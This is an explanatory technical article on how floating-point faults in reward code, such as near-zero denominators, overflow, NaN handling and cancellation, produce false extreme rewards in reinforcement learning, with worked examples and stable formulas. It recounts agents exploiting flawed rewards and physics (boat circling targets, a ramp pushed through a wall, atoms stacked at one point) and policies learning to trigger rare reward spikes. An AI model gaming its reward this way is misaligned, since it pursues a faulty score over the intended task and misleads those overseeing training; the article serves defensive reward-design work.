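# Floating-point NaN, overflow and division faults that produce false extreme rewards

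## How floating-point numbers fail and how a failure becomes reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a number called the reward as large as possible. Ordinary code computes the reward, usually in floating-point arithmetic, the finite-precision system computers use for fractions and very large or very small numbers. Dividing by a number close to zero, or computing a product too large for the format, can turn an uneventful moment in a simulation into a reward far above what the designer thought possible. This spike is unrelated to success at the task, but the reward is the training algorithm's only measure of success, so the algorithm shifts behaviour toward whatever produced the spike.

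### Reward, return and policy

OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens an introductory course, describes the basic loop of reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes its environment and chooses an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), a single number that depends on the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. A series of these steps from a starting state is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, sometimes with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, now usually a neural network.

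Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[R(τ)], where τ is an episode the policy produces and E is the average over all such episodes. Because J(π) is an average, one enormous return can dominate it.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, adjust the policy directly. Their key idea, according to OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, is to "push up the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return". The size of the change depends on the action's advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy does on average from the same state. Other algorithms estimate the value of each state as the reward there plus the value of the next state, so an enormous reward in one state also raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it. Neither kind of algorithm checks whether the reward was deserved.

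*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented" and collects 26 anecdotes of the consequences. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, badly placed targets let an agent score on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. It circled a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. In a hide-and-seek game built on the physics engine MuJoCo, the hiding team exploited the contact physics by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Arithmetic is also part of the implementation, so an agent can exploit its faults too.

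### The parts of a floating-point number

Most current hardware follows the floating-point standard IEEE 754, whose latest revision is IEEE (2019). A binary floating-point number has a sign s, an exponent e and a significand m, which holds its digits, and its value is (−1)^s × 2^e × m. For normal numbers m is at least 1 and less than 2, so its leading digit is always 1 and the format stores only the remaining digits, called the fraction. In binary32, which programmers usually call float, the sign takes one bit, the exponent eight and the fraction 23. The implicit leading digit brings the precision p to 24 binary digits. Binary64, or double, has a precision of 53.

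Machine learning also uses two 16-bit formats. Binary16 divides its bits fairly evenly between range and precision. Bfloat16, which is not an IEEE 754 format, keeps the eight exponent bits of binary32 and cuts the fraction to seven bits. In each format the largest finite number is 2^emax × (2 − 2^(1−p)), where emax is the largest exponent and p is the precision in bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite value | Gap just above 1 |
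|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |
| binary32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.40 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| binary64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A reward of 1,000,000 is well within the range of bfloat16 but too large for binary16. The same faulty formula can therefore give a huge finite reward on one machine and infinity on another that uses a different floating-point format.

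The gap between one representable number and the next is called the ulp (unit in the last place), and it doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two. By default, a result that falls between two representable numbers is rounded to the nearer one. In binary32, the ulp is 0.0625 at one million and 2 at 16,777,216, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. In the 16-bit formats, a running total that grows by 1 per step stops growing at 2,048 in binary16 and at 256 in bfloat16.

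Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In binary64, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 rounds to −10²⁰. When a reward formula subtracts two nearly equal rounded numbers, the result can similarly lose most of its correct digits, which is called catastrophic cancellation.

### Infinity, NaN and the five exceptions

Besides finite numbers, every format includes the non-finite values positive infinity, negative infinity and NaN ("not a number"). These values let a program continue after an operation that has no ordinary answer. The binary formats reserve the highest exponent code for them. With that exponent, a fraction of all zeros means infinity and any other fraction means NaN.

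IEEE defines five exceptions. By default the operation delivers a substitute result, the hardware or software raises a status flag, and the program continues.

| Exception | When it arises | Examples | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | No usefully definable result exists | 0/0, ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞, √−1 | Quiet NaN |
| Division by zero | Finite operands have an exactly infinite result | 1/0, −2/0 | Infinity with the correct sign |
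| Overflow | The rounded result exceeds the largest finite number | 10³⁰ × 10³⁰ in binary32 | Infinity |
| Underflow | A non-zero result is too small for a normal number | 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ in binary32 | Zero or a tiny number |
| Inexact | Rounding changed the result | 1/3 | The rounded result |

One fault can lead to another. The underflow in the table gives zero, dividing 1 by that zero gives infinity, and subtracting one such infinity from another gives NaN. The result of an overflow also depends on the rounding mode. A program that rounds to nearest, the usual setting, gets infinity, but one that rounds toward zero gets the largest finite number. In binary32 that is a reward of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which a test for infinity will not catch.

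A program can read the status flags afterwards, and according to Intel's compiler documentation, they distinguish an infinity caused by overflow from one caused by division by zero. A program can also enable traps. According to GNU's documentation, an exception then sends the program a signal that terminates it unless the programmer has arranged otherwise. Without traps or a check of the flags, there is no visible sign of the exception.

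Checking floating-point exception flags can miss an absurd reward caused by a near-zero denominator. For example, dividing 1 by 10⁻³⁰ in binary32 gives about 10³⁰, a legal finite number. The only flag this can raise is inexact, which is not a useful warning because almost any calculation of some length raises it. Dividing 1 by exactly zero would raise the divide-by-zero flag.

Documentation is not unanimous about 0/0. Stable-Baselines3 is a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, and in Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs* the entry for 0/0 stands under division by zero, with a signaling NaN as the result. That is wrong on both counts. Under the IEEE rules 0/0 is an invalid operation and by default gives a quiet NaN, and Oracle lists it the same way. (The Stable-Baselines3 list also has ∞ × 1 among the invalid operations. That product is simply infinity; the invalid one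 is 0 × ∞.)

A signaling NaN raises a new invalid exception when almost any later calculation uses it, while a quiet NaN usually passes through without raising another flag, so NaN + 1 is just NaN. Stable-Baselines3 demonstrates this with NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. Even with NumPy set to raise an error on every floating-point fault, adding 1.0 to an existing NaN raises nothing. Only the operation that creates the NaN raises an error, so a later check has to test the values themselves.

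### What a faulty reward does to the learner

A fault can produce a finite but enormous reward. For example, 99 episodes in a batch of 100 might return about 1,000 each, while the faulty one returns 1,000,000. Many implementations rescale the advantages in a batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they update the policy. If the returns are used as the advantages, the average here is 10,990 and the standard deviation is about 99,400. After rescaling, the faulty episode has an advantage of about +9.95 and each of the others about −0.10. Two unaffected episodes that returned 900 and 1,100, a difference worth learning from, are then only 0.002 apart.

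So the update pushes hard toward every action in the spike episode, including those that had nothing to do with the spike, and carries almost no information about which of the other episodes went better. Without rescaling, the imbalance is the same and the update is larger. Capping the size of the update, another common precaution, shortens the step but doesn't change its direction. The average return climbs as it would if training were going well, and every number in the log is valid, even though the policy is learning the wrong behaviour.

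An infinite or NaN reward usually wrecks a network trained with a gradient method. Each weight changes by a multiple of the gradient, and a NaN reward makes the gradient NaN, so the weights it reaches become NaN too. The network then outputs NaN for every input, and later training on good data can't repair it. An infinite reward can have the same effect, because the average of a batch that contains an infinite return is infinite, and subtracting that average from the infinite return gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN. Stable-Baselines3 warns that this can leave a model "completely corrupted", but gives no measurement of how often it happens. The run is lost, but someone is likely to notice, and the policy has not learned to exploit the fault. In optimizers that only rank candidates by score, without gradients, a candidate with an infinite score can win.

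A NaN is hardest to detect when later code turns it into an ordinary good score. Programs often clean up numerical values between the reward function and the learner. Suppose every valid reward in a task is negative, such as a penalty for energy use, and the code replaces NaN with 0. A step whose state or reward is numerically invalid then earns more than any valid step can. (Comparisons and clipping can have similar effects, because NaN counts as neither larger nor smaller than any number.) The returns stay within the range the designer expected, and the weights stay finite. A check for non-finite values would catch the failure only if it ran before the replacement.

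### Why a rare spike still pays

Even a very rare numerical fault can make a policy that triggers it score higher than honest play. Suppose honest play earns 1,000 per episode, and another policy triggers a spike of 1,000,000 in one episode out of a hundred. That policy averages at least 10,000 per episode, ten times as much as honest play, even if it earns nothing in the other 99. With one spike per thousand episodes, it would still match honest play. If it plays honestly whenever there is no spike, any chance of a spike raises its average above 1,000. A person who watches 20 episodes of the one-in-a-hundred policy has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no spike.

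The KL penalty, a common safeguard when training language models on human feedback, does not help much either. It penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from that of the starting policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and shows that the penalty can fail to keep reward and usefulness together when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the starting policy.

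The construction raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward is then at least roughly c. As t grows, less probability has to move, and under a heavy tail the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues also give an approximation, α log(α/q), for the KL divergence from raising one outcome's probability from q to a larger but still small α. For a spike that the starting policy meets once in 100,000 episodes and the trained policy once in 100, this is 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), which is very little for a tenfold rise in return.

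Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that score text, and found the scores consistent with light tails. In one model, using the best input from an adversarial search 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.026 to the reward. By contrast, a reward formula with a near-zero denominator can have a tail that is heavy for practical purposes, cut off only at the limit of the number format. If the denominator d is spread evenly near zero, the chance that 1/d exceeds t falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t halves the chance. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward removes the problem. With a ceiling of 2,000 on an episode's return, a spike in one episode out of a hundred contributes at most 20 to the average and is no longer worth pursuing.

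Rarity offers some protection, because an algorithm cannot reinforce a spike that has never occurred in training, but the protection is weak. Suppose an untrained policy reaches the faulty state once in 100,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 random episodes will miss it 99 times in 100. A training run of a million episodes would reach it about ten times on average even if the policy never changed, and each encounter makes the next one more likely. With a near-zero denominator, training may not have to reach the fault by chance, because the reward already rises as the denominator shrinks and ordinary small improvements lead toward the fault. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes a similar argument about finished agents, for which standard evaluation is highly inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create "a false sense of safety". It recommends adversarial testing, a deliberate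 search for the failures.

Two kinds of tool look for numerical faults more directly. Sound analyzers such as Astrée and Fluctuat examine a program without running it and, under their stated assumptions, miss no fault of the kind they look for. They can also raise false alarms about faults that no real execution can produce. A numerical sanitizer adds code to a program to report numerical faults in the executions actually run. It can't rule out faults in states those executions didn't reach, which is a reason to keep it on during training, when the optimizer drives the code into states that random tests never visited.

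## Checking the reward formula for division, overflow and cancellation

A reviewer can find many numerical faults by reading the reward code before running any tool. For each operation, the reviewer works out the range of values that can reach it, including values that no sensible behaviour would produce, and what the operation returns at the ends of that range. The most useful number to write down for each term is its ceiling, the largest value it can return for any input, because an optimizer may eventually find that input. A term with no ceiling can usually be rewritten to have one.

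### Division

Programmers often reward closeness to a target with 1/d, where d is the distance. The reward is 1 at a distance of 1 but rises to 1,000 at 0.001 and 1,000,000 at 0.000001, and it is infinite at zero. In binary16, the reward overflows to infinity before d reaches zero, because 1/0.00001 is 100,000, which is too large for the format.

Adding a constant to the denominator limits how large the term can get. If d cannot be negative, 1/(d + 0.01) never exceeds 100. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* documents a task where a simulated robot hand turns a cube to a target orientation. The reward divides 1.0 by the absolute rotation error plus 0.1, so the term is at most 10 per step.

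*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), a paper on planning algorithms, uses a similar formula on grid maps, w(1/(1 + m))^p, where m is the number of grid moves to the goal, w is 0.1 and p is 3. On any square other than the goal, m is at least 1, so an agent receives at most 0.0125 per step. The goal gives a reward of 3, which an agent standing next to it would need 240 steps to match without discounting.

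Adding a constant to the denominator prevents false extreme rewards only if the constant is large enough. Many programs add 10⁻⁸ because it has little effect on ordinary values. In binary32, this prevents division by exactly zero, but 1/(d + 10⁻⁸) can still reach 100,000,000, which is a reward spike in almost any task. In binary16, 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero, so it doesn't prevent division by zero at all. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives the smallest positive number in that format as 5.96 × 10⁻⁸.

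Guarding the denominator does not cap the reward if the numerator can grow, and even a tiny numerator can produce a huge reward when the denominator is far smaller. Suppose the reward for efficient walking is the distance covered divided by the energy used. A robot that stands still might drift 0.0001 metres because of small errors in the simulated contact with the floor, while its motors use 0.000000001 joules. The formula then gives 100,000 metres per joule. It is often better to use the distance minus some weight times the energy, which for this robot is close to zero. Rewards that divide by a measured running time have the same weakness.

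The usual guard, which adds a constant to the denominator, fails when the denominator can be negative, because it only moves the point where the quotient becomes infinite. Negative denominators are easy to overlook. For example, mechanical power (torque times angular velocity) is negative when a motor brakes, and the gap between two surfaces is negative when a simulator lets them overlap. The table compares an unguarded reciprocal, the usual guard and a formula that works for both signs, with values rounded.

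| x | 1/x | 1/(x + 0.01) | x/(x² + 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | infinity | 100 | 0 |
| −0.009999 | −100 | 1,000,000 | −50 |
| −0.01 | −100 | infinity | −50 |
| −0.010001 | −100 | −1,000,000 | −50 |

Adding 0.01 to the denominator of 1/x moves the pole from 0 to −0.01, and a policy can reach that value by braking slightly or pressing two objects slightly together. If only the size of x matters, 1/(|x| + 0.01) is at most 100. If the sign matters, x/(x² + c²) stays between −1/(2c) and 1/(2c), and is close to 1/x when |x| is much larger than c. If negative values are meaningless in the task, the code should treat the step as invalid. Clipping the final reward is a further precaution, but it has its own problems with NaN.

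Searches do find inputs like a distance of exactly zero. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues) collects anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best-scoring candidates. One of these researchers, William Punch, worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, ideally a new structure resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The algorithm found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space.

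The physicists patched the model to prevent this and tried again. The new results also had excellent energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues give no formula for the energy, so we can't tell whether the first result came from a division, an overflow or a model not meant to apply at zero distance. Whichever it was, a reviewer could have exposed the fault by calling the energy function once with two atoms in the same place. The second failure is a reason to check every term, not only the one that just failed, before restarting the search.

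### Exponentials and logarithms

The exponential function overflows at small inputs, returning infinity. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the limit is about 11 in binary16 and 88.7 in both binary32 and bfloat16. In binary64 it is about 709.8.

A reward can become absurdly large long before it overflows. One example is exp(v/T), where v is a robot's speed and T is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the reward rises. With T = 0.1, a speed of 1.4 metres per second gives exp(14), or about 1.2 million. At 8 metres per second the reward is about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is still finite in binary32, and at 9 it overflows to infinity.

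An exponential is a safe reward only when its argument can't be positive. For a distance d, exp(−d²) is 1 when d is zero and falls toward 0 as d grows, so no distance can produce a spike, and even an infinite distance gives 0. However, exp(−d²) can fall too fast to be useful. It is about 0.0000001 at a distance of 4, and in binary32 it is exactly zero beyond about 10.2, so an agent that starts further away gets no signal about which direction is better. Dividing d by a typical distance for the task before squaring fixes this. The function 1/(1 + d²) also never exceeds 1, and it falls much more slowly.

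The logarithm of zero is negative infinity, and the logarithm of a negative number is NaN. The sign in front of the logarithm determines whether an argument of zero produces a reward of positive or negative infinity. Some agents get a bonus of −log p for reaching an improbable state, where p is a model's estimate of that state's probability. If the code computes p as an exponential, p underflows to zero in binary32 once the argument falls below about −104, and the bonus becomes positive infinity. Keeping the logarithm throughout and never computing p avoids this. The bonus for a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ is then correctly 200.

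A reward of −log d, where d is distance, is infinite at d = 0. This is easy to miss because the reward grows slowly as d shrinks, reaching only 13.8 at d = 0.000001. Using −log(d + 0.01) instead caps the reward at about 4.6.

Ratios of exponentials can produce NaN even when the true answer is an ordinary number. For example, the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, is commonly written in two ways. At x = 100 in binary32, e^x/(1 + e^x) becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, while the algebraically equal 1/(1 + e^(−x)) gives 1. At x = −100, the second form divides 1 by infinity and gives 0, which is also right to within rounding.

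Softmax extends the logistic function to several numbers. It turns scores x₁ to xₙ into positive shares that add up to 1 by dividing each e^(xⱼ) by the sum of the exponentials. A related function, log-sum-exp, is the logarithm of that sum and serves as a smooth substitute for the maximum. Calculated directly in binary32, softmax divides infinity by infinity for the scores 100 and 99, and zero by zero for −200 and −201. Both results are NaN, although the correct first share is about 0.731 in each case.

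The stable method first finds the largest score, a, and subtracts it from all of them. Every exponential e^(xᵢ − a) is between 0 and 1, and the one for the largest score is exactly 1. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, which is at least 1, so neither overflow nor division by zero can occur. Log-sum-exp equals a plus the logarithm of the same sum. For the scores 100 and 99, the sum is 1 + e⁻¹, or about 1.368, the softmax share of the first score is 1/1.368, and the log-sum-exp is about 100.313. Any term that underflows to zero is too small to affect the sum.

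Blanchard and colleagues analysed the rounding errors and found that shifting the scores loses little or no accuracy. They also examined a version of softmax that avoids the division by computing exp(xⱼ − y), where y is the log-sum-exp. That version tends to be less accurate, and its error bound grows as the scores become larger or more spread out. The Python library SciPy used it for softmax in version 1.3.1. Its errors are small compared with a reward spike, so a reviewer doesn't need to treat it as a fault, but new code may as well use the division.

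The scores still have to be finite, because a direct implementation of the shift computes ∞ − ∞ when the largest score is infinite. A reward that divides by a log-sum-exp can also have a near-zero denominator, because the log-sum-exp of n scores is close to zero when they are all near −log n.

### Square roots, lengths and angles

The square root of a negative number is NaN. In reward code, the negative number usually comes from rounding error in a quantity that should be zero or slightly positive, such as a variance.

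When a program computes the length of a vector, √(x² + y²), the squares can overflow or round to zero before it takes the root. Suppose all the arithmetic is in binary16 and a target is 300 metres away in one direction and 400 in the other. The distance is 500 metres, but 300² is 90,000, which overflows, so the program computes an infinite distance. For a target 0.0001 metres away, the square is 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero. The program then computes a distance of zero, and a reward of 1/distance becomes infinite instead of 10,000.

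Most math libraries have a hypot function that avoids both failures. In effect, it divides the coordinates by the largest one, sums their squares, takes the square root and multiplies by the largest coordinate. In binary32, the same failures occur only with coordinates above about 10¹⁹ or below about 10⁻²², so they matter much less for ordinary positions. They can still occur if a simulation diverges and sends an object far away.

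Angle calculations can fail in a more common situation, when two vectors point in the same direction. A reward for facing the right way may use the angle between vectors u and v, usually computed as acos(u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖)). Here u·v is the dot product, ‖u‖ is the length of u, and acos is the inverse cosine, which accepts only inputs from −1 to 1. The fraction should be exactly 1 when the directions match, but rounding can leave it just above 1, and acos then returns NaN.

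Programmers have repeatedly reported getting NaN from arccosine when its argument was slightly above 1. In *Arcos returns nan*, a thread on the NumPy mailing list, João Quinta da Fonseca described a dot product that looked like 1.0 however he printed it but tested as greater than 1. *deltaangle between identical vectors return nan*, a bug report for a Python vector library, concerned the angle between a vector and itself. A 2019 PHP bug report involved acos(1.0000000000000002). A PHP developer closed it as correct behaviour and thought the C library probably explained why two systems gave different results.

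So the NaN appears at perfect alignment, which the reward trains the agent to achieve, and it may appear on one machine but not another. A reviewer can easily find the pattern by searching the reward code for acos applied to the dot product of two normalized vectors. *acos-without-saturate* describes an automatic check that flags this pattern in graphics programs.

Limiting the fraction to the range from −1 to 1 before taking acos removes this NaN, but small angles remain inaccurate. Near zero, the cosine of an angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so it changes very little with θ. The largest binary32 number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, and its acos is about 0.00035 radians, or 0.02 degrees, so the formula cannot return a smaller nonzero angle. If the true angle is 0.0002 radians, the cosine rounds to 1 and the formula gives zero. A reward of 1/θ is then infinity instead of 5,000.

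*Computing Angle Between Vectors*, a note by a graphics programmer, also warns against using acos for vectors that are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The stable form in three dimensions is atan2(‖u × v‖, u·v), where u × v is the cross product, whose length is proportional to the sine of the angle. This form is accurate for both small and large angles because atan2 takes the sine and cosine parts separately. However, in most languages atan2(0, 0) returns 0, so a zero-length vector counts as perfectly aligned with every vector. An agent rewarded for moving in the right direction could then earn the full reward by not moving. The acos formula would instead compute 0/0 and produce a visible NaN. Code that uses atan2 has to check the lengths of the vectors first.

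Code for robot hands often computes a rotation error from a quaternion, four numbers that represent a rotation. The error is 2 asin(min(s, 1)), where s is the length of the quaternion's last three components and asin is the inverse sine. The minimum prevents the NaN that asin would return if rounding pushed s above 1. The formula is accurate for small rotations, where s is near zero, and least accurate near 180 degrees, which matters less in a task that rewards small errors.

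Some training methods also differentiate the reward or a loss built from the same formula. The derivative of acos is infinite at −1 and 1, so limiting its input to the range from −1 to 1 doesn't protect the gradient. A contributor to *Numerically stable acos dot product derivative?*, a thread on the forum of the machine learning library PyTorch, limited the input to slightly inside that range. Another suggestion was to leave out acos and use the dot product itself, which is often the simplest choice for a reward. The cosine of the angle rises as the vectors align and stays between −1 and 1 apart from rounding, though the code still has to handle vectors of length zero.

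### Cancellation

Subtracting two nearly equal floating-point numbers is usually exact, but earlier rounding errors that were small compared with the original numbers may be large compared with the difference. These errors alone make the reward noisy. They produce a spike or a NaN when the program then divides by the difference or takes its square root or logarithm.

The standard example is the variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. A common shortcut computes it as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, because a program can then go through the values once and keep only two running totals. Consider pairs of rewards near 1,000 that differ by 0.02. Each pair has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001. But the squares are near 1,000,000, where the binary32 ulp is 0.0625, or 625 times the variance. When every step rounds to binary32,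 the shortcut gives these results:

| Rewards | Mean of squares | Square of mean | Computed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000.00 and 1000.02 | 1,000,020 | 1,000,020 | 0 |
| 1000.01 and 1000.03 | 1,000,040 | 1,000,040.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 1000.08 and 1000.10 | 1,000,180 | 1,000,179.9375 | 0.0625 |

Suppose the program uses this variance to rescale the rewards, dividing each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation plus 10⁻⁸. The higher reward in each pair should become 1. For the first pair, the program computes 0.01/(0 + 10⁻⁸), which is 1,000,000. For the second, it takes the square root of a negative number and gets NaN. For the third, it gets a standard deviation of 0.25, so the result is 0.04, which is wrong but unlikely to attract attention.

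Chan, Golub and Leveque (1983), in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance*, call the shortcut potentially "disastrous" and describe a negative result as "a blessing in disguise" because it at least alerts the programmer. Reward code often loses this warning. If the code replaces negative variances with zero to avoid the NaN, the second pair also produces 1,000,000.

Switching to binary64 fixes this example, but the shortcut can still fail on other data. *computing variance*, a post about statistical software, applies it to the five whole numbers from 10,000,000,001 to 10,000,000,005 in R, which uses binary64. The true variance is 2.5, but the shortcut gives 16,384. The sum of the five squares is about 5 × 10²⁰, where the binary64 ulp is 65,536. The formula divides by 4, so the result of 16,384 is a rounding step of one ulp divided by 4.

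The simplest repair is to compute the mean in one pass through the data, then average the squared distances from it in a second. For the first pair, the mean is 1000.01, the distances are −0.01 and 0.01, and the average of their squares is 0.0001. The numbers being squared are all small, and the result can't be negative because the program only adds the squares.

If the rewards arrive one at a time, Welford's algorithm needs only one pass. It keeps a count k, the mean so far M and a running sum S of squared distances, with M and S starting at zero. For each new value x it does the following:

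1. Increase k by 1 and compute δ = x − M.
2. Add δ/k to M.
3. Add δ × (x − M) to S, using the new M.

The variance is S/k, or S/(k − 1) when the values are a sample from a larger population. With the rewards 1000.00 and 1000.02, the first value sets M to 1000 and leaves S at 0. For the second, δ is 0.02, M becomes 1000.01 and S becomes 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Dividing S by 2 gives a variance of 0.0001.

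Chan and colleagues measure how hard it is to compute a data set's variance accurately, roughly by dividing the mean by the standard deviation. That ratio is 100,000 here. The error of the shortcut can grow with the square of the ratio, but the error of Welford's algorithm can grow only in proportion to it. With any method, rounding the rewards to binary32 can alone change the variance by about 0.6 percent at this ratio, which is harmless for a reward.

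They also recommend subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from all the values beforehand. In the example, subtracting 1,000 leaves 0.00 and 0.02, and even the shortcut works well on those. If the estimate is within one standard deviation of the true mean, the ratio-based measure of difficulty falls to at most √2. A single value picked at random from the data is usually a good enough estimate.

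Training programs often run many copies of a simulation in parallel, each with its own statistics. Chan and colleagues give a safe way to merge the statistics of two groups. If the groups have m and n values, the combined S (the sum of squared deviations from the mean) is the sum of their S values plus mn/(m + n) times the squared difference between their means. A program that instead merges running totals of x and x² reintroduces cancellation, even if each copy used a sound method.

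Even a correctly computed variance can be zero or close to it when the rewards so far have barely changed. The divisor needs a minimum large enough to keep the result below an acceptable ceiling, as the 0.01 does in 1/(d + 0.01).

Several other subtractions have well-known replacements. The results in the table are for binary32.

| Expression | Input | Direct result | Correct result | Stable form |
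|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − cos θ | θ = 0.0001 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 sin²(θ/2) |
| e^x − 1 | x = 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | expm1(x) |
| log(1 + x) | x = 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | log1p(x) |
| √(x² + 1) − x | x = 10,000 | 0 | 0.00005 | 1/(√(x² + 1) + x) |

Most languages include expm1 and log1p in their standard math libraries. None of the zeros would matter much if the program added them to a reward, but dividing by any of them would give infinity.

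### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write some reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an influential early system, Eureka, which had GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots and ran an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates. Most of the formulas in such a search may go unread, so faults that a careful programmer would notice could remain in the code.

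No research paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a reward spike caused by the arithmetic in a model-written reward formula, or an agent that exploited such a spike. This is only weak evidence that these faults are rare. Eureka judges its candidates by a separate measure of task success, so a formula that spikes and ruins training will probably score badly, and the search will discard it without anyone learning why. That measure gives some protection if it doesn't contain the same fault.

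Prompts differ in how many of these faults they would prevent. Eureka's prompt suggests an exponential with a temperature as one way to bring a reward into a fixed range, but doesn't require bounds. The exponential is safe in the form exp(−d/T) but not as exp(v/T). *RDA* (2026) compares its system with a version of Eureka whose prompt tells the model to bring every component into the range from 0 to 1 before taking a weighted sum. If the code does this and the weights are positive, the total can't exceed the sum of the weights, but a reviewer still has to check that the code follows the prompt.

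The automatic checks in these systems mostly establish that the code runs. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applies the approach to a racing game, the system calls each new reward function on randomly sampled states and actions. If the function fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again. This test could catch division by zero in plain Python, which raises an error, but the array operations of NumPy and PyTorch, which most training code uses, return infinity by default and continue. Random states are also unlikely to trigger the fault. If a distance d is sampled uniformly between 0 and 1 metre, 1/d exceeds 1,000,000 only about once in a million calls.

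The language model may also notice a fault later, from training feedback. According to *RDA*, Eureka gives the model the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward component after training. A large spike should show up in the maximum, but the model has to recognise it as a fault, which is harder without a normal size to compare it with. *Text2Touch* (2025), which uses model-written rewards to train a robot hand with touch sensors, found that the scale of the rewards varied so widely that one fixed bonus for success could hamper learning. It let the language model set the scale of the bonus inside each formula.

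Running the reward formula is more reliable than asking a language model to review its arithmetic. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) studied models that predict a program's output by reasoning through its code, and lists mishandling NaN and infinity as one type of error. In its example, Google's Gemini evaluated −∞ + ∞ as 0 instead of NaN. The example doesn't involve rewards, and a single case doesn't establish an error rate, but a reviewer who made this mistake would think a failed step had earned an ordinary reward of zero.

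A better test calls the finished function on chosen inputs, in the same number format as training. The inputs should include a distance of exactly zero, identical and opposite vectors, a zero vector, a stationary robot, a small negative gap between surfaces, the highest speed the simulator allows and a batch of equal rewards. The test should check every result for NaN and infinity and compare it with the ceiling from the formula.

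## What comparisons, clipping and ranking do with NaN and infinity

Testing the reward function on chosen inputs catches a NaN that the formula itself produces, but a NaN can also come from the simulated state, such as a robot's height after a physics error. The NaN then passes through the code between the simulator and the learner, which decides when episodes end, clips rewards, ranks candidates and cleans up bad values. Any of this code can turn the NaN into an ordinary number, sometimes the best score in the batch.

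### Comparisons and termination checks

Every comparison of NaN with <, ≤, >, ≥ or = is false, so two conditions that agree for all ordinary numbers can disagree for NaN. The table shows three ways to end an episode when a robot's height h, in metres, leaves its normal range.

| Height | End if h < 0.3 | End if h < 0.3 or h > 2 | End unless 0.3 ≤ h ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | continues | continues | continues |
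| 0.1 | ends | ends | ends |
| +∞ | continues | ends | ends |
| NaN | continues | continues | ends |

The first two checks test for a bad height, and those tests are false for NaN, so they don't end the episode. The third check ends the episode unless the height tests as acceptable. That test is also false for NaN, so the episode ends.

Both styles are in common use. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* lists eleven simulated robots that researchers use as standard tasks. In the source code, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid continue only while the height is inside a "healthy" range, so a NaN height ends the episode. Ant also requires every number in the state to be finite. But InvertedDoublePendulum, which balances two linked poles on a cart, ends only if the tip's height is at most 1, and a NaN height never satisfies that. (MuJoCo usually resets a simulation with NaN positions before these checks run, so they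 matter most with other simulators or with the reset turned off.)

Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in thousands of parallel simulations on a GPU, mostly ends episodes by testing for failure. Its version of Ant ends an episode when the torso is lower than 0.31 metres. If the height becomes NaN, this comparison is false, so the episode runs until its time limit.

Isaac Lab's check for a robot that has tipped over can also create a NaN. It computes the tilt with an arccosine and ends the episode if the angle exceeds a limit. For a robot that is exactly upside down, rounding can push the input just below −1, where the arccosine returns NaN. Testing whether NaN exceeds the limit gives false, so the episode continues. This probably lasts only a step or two, because any small movement brings the input back into range.

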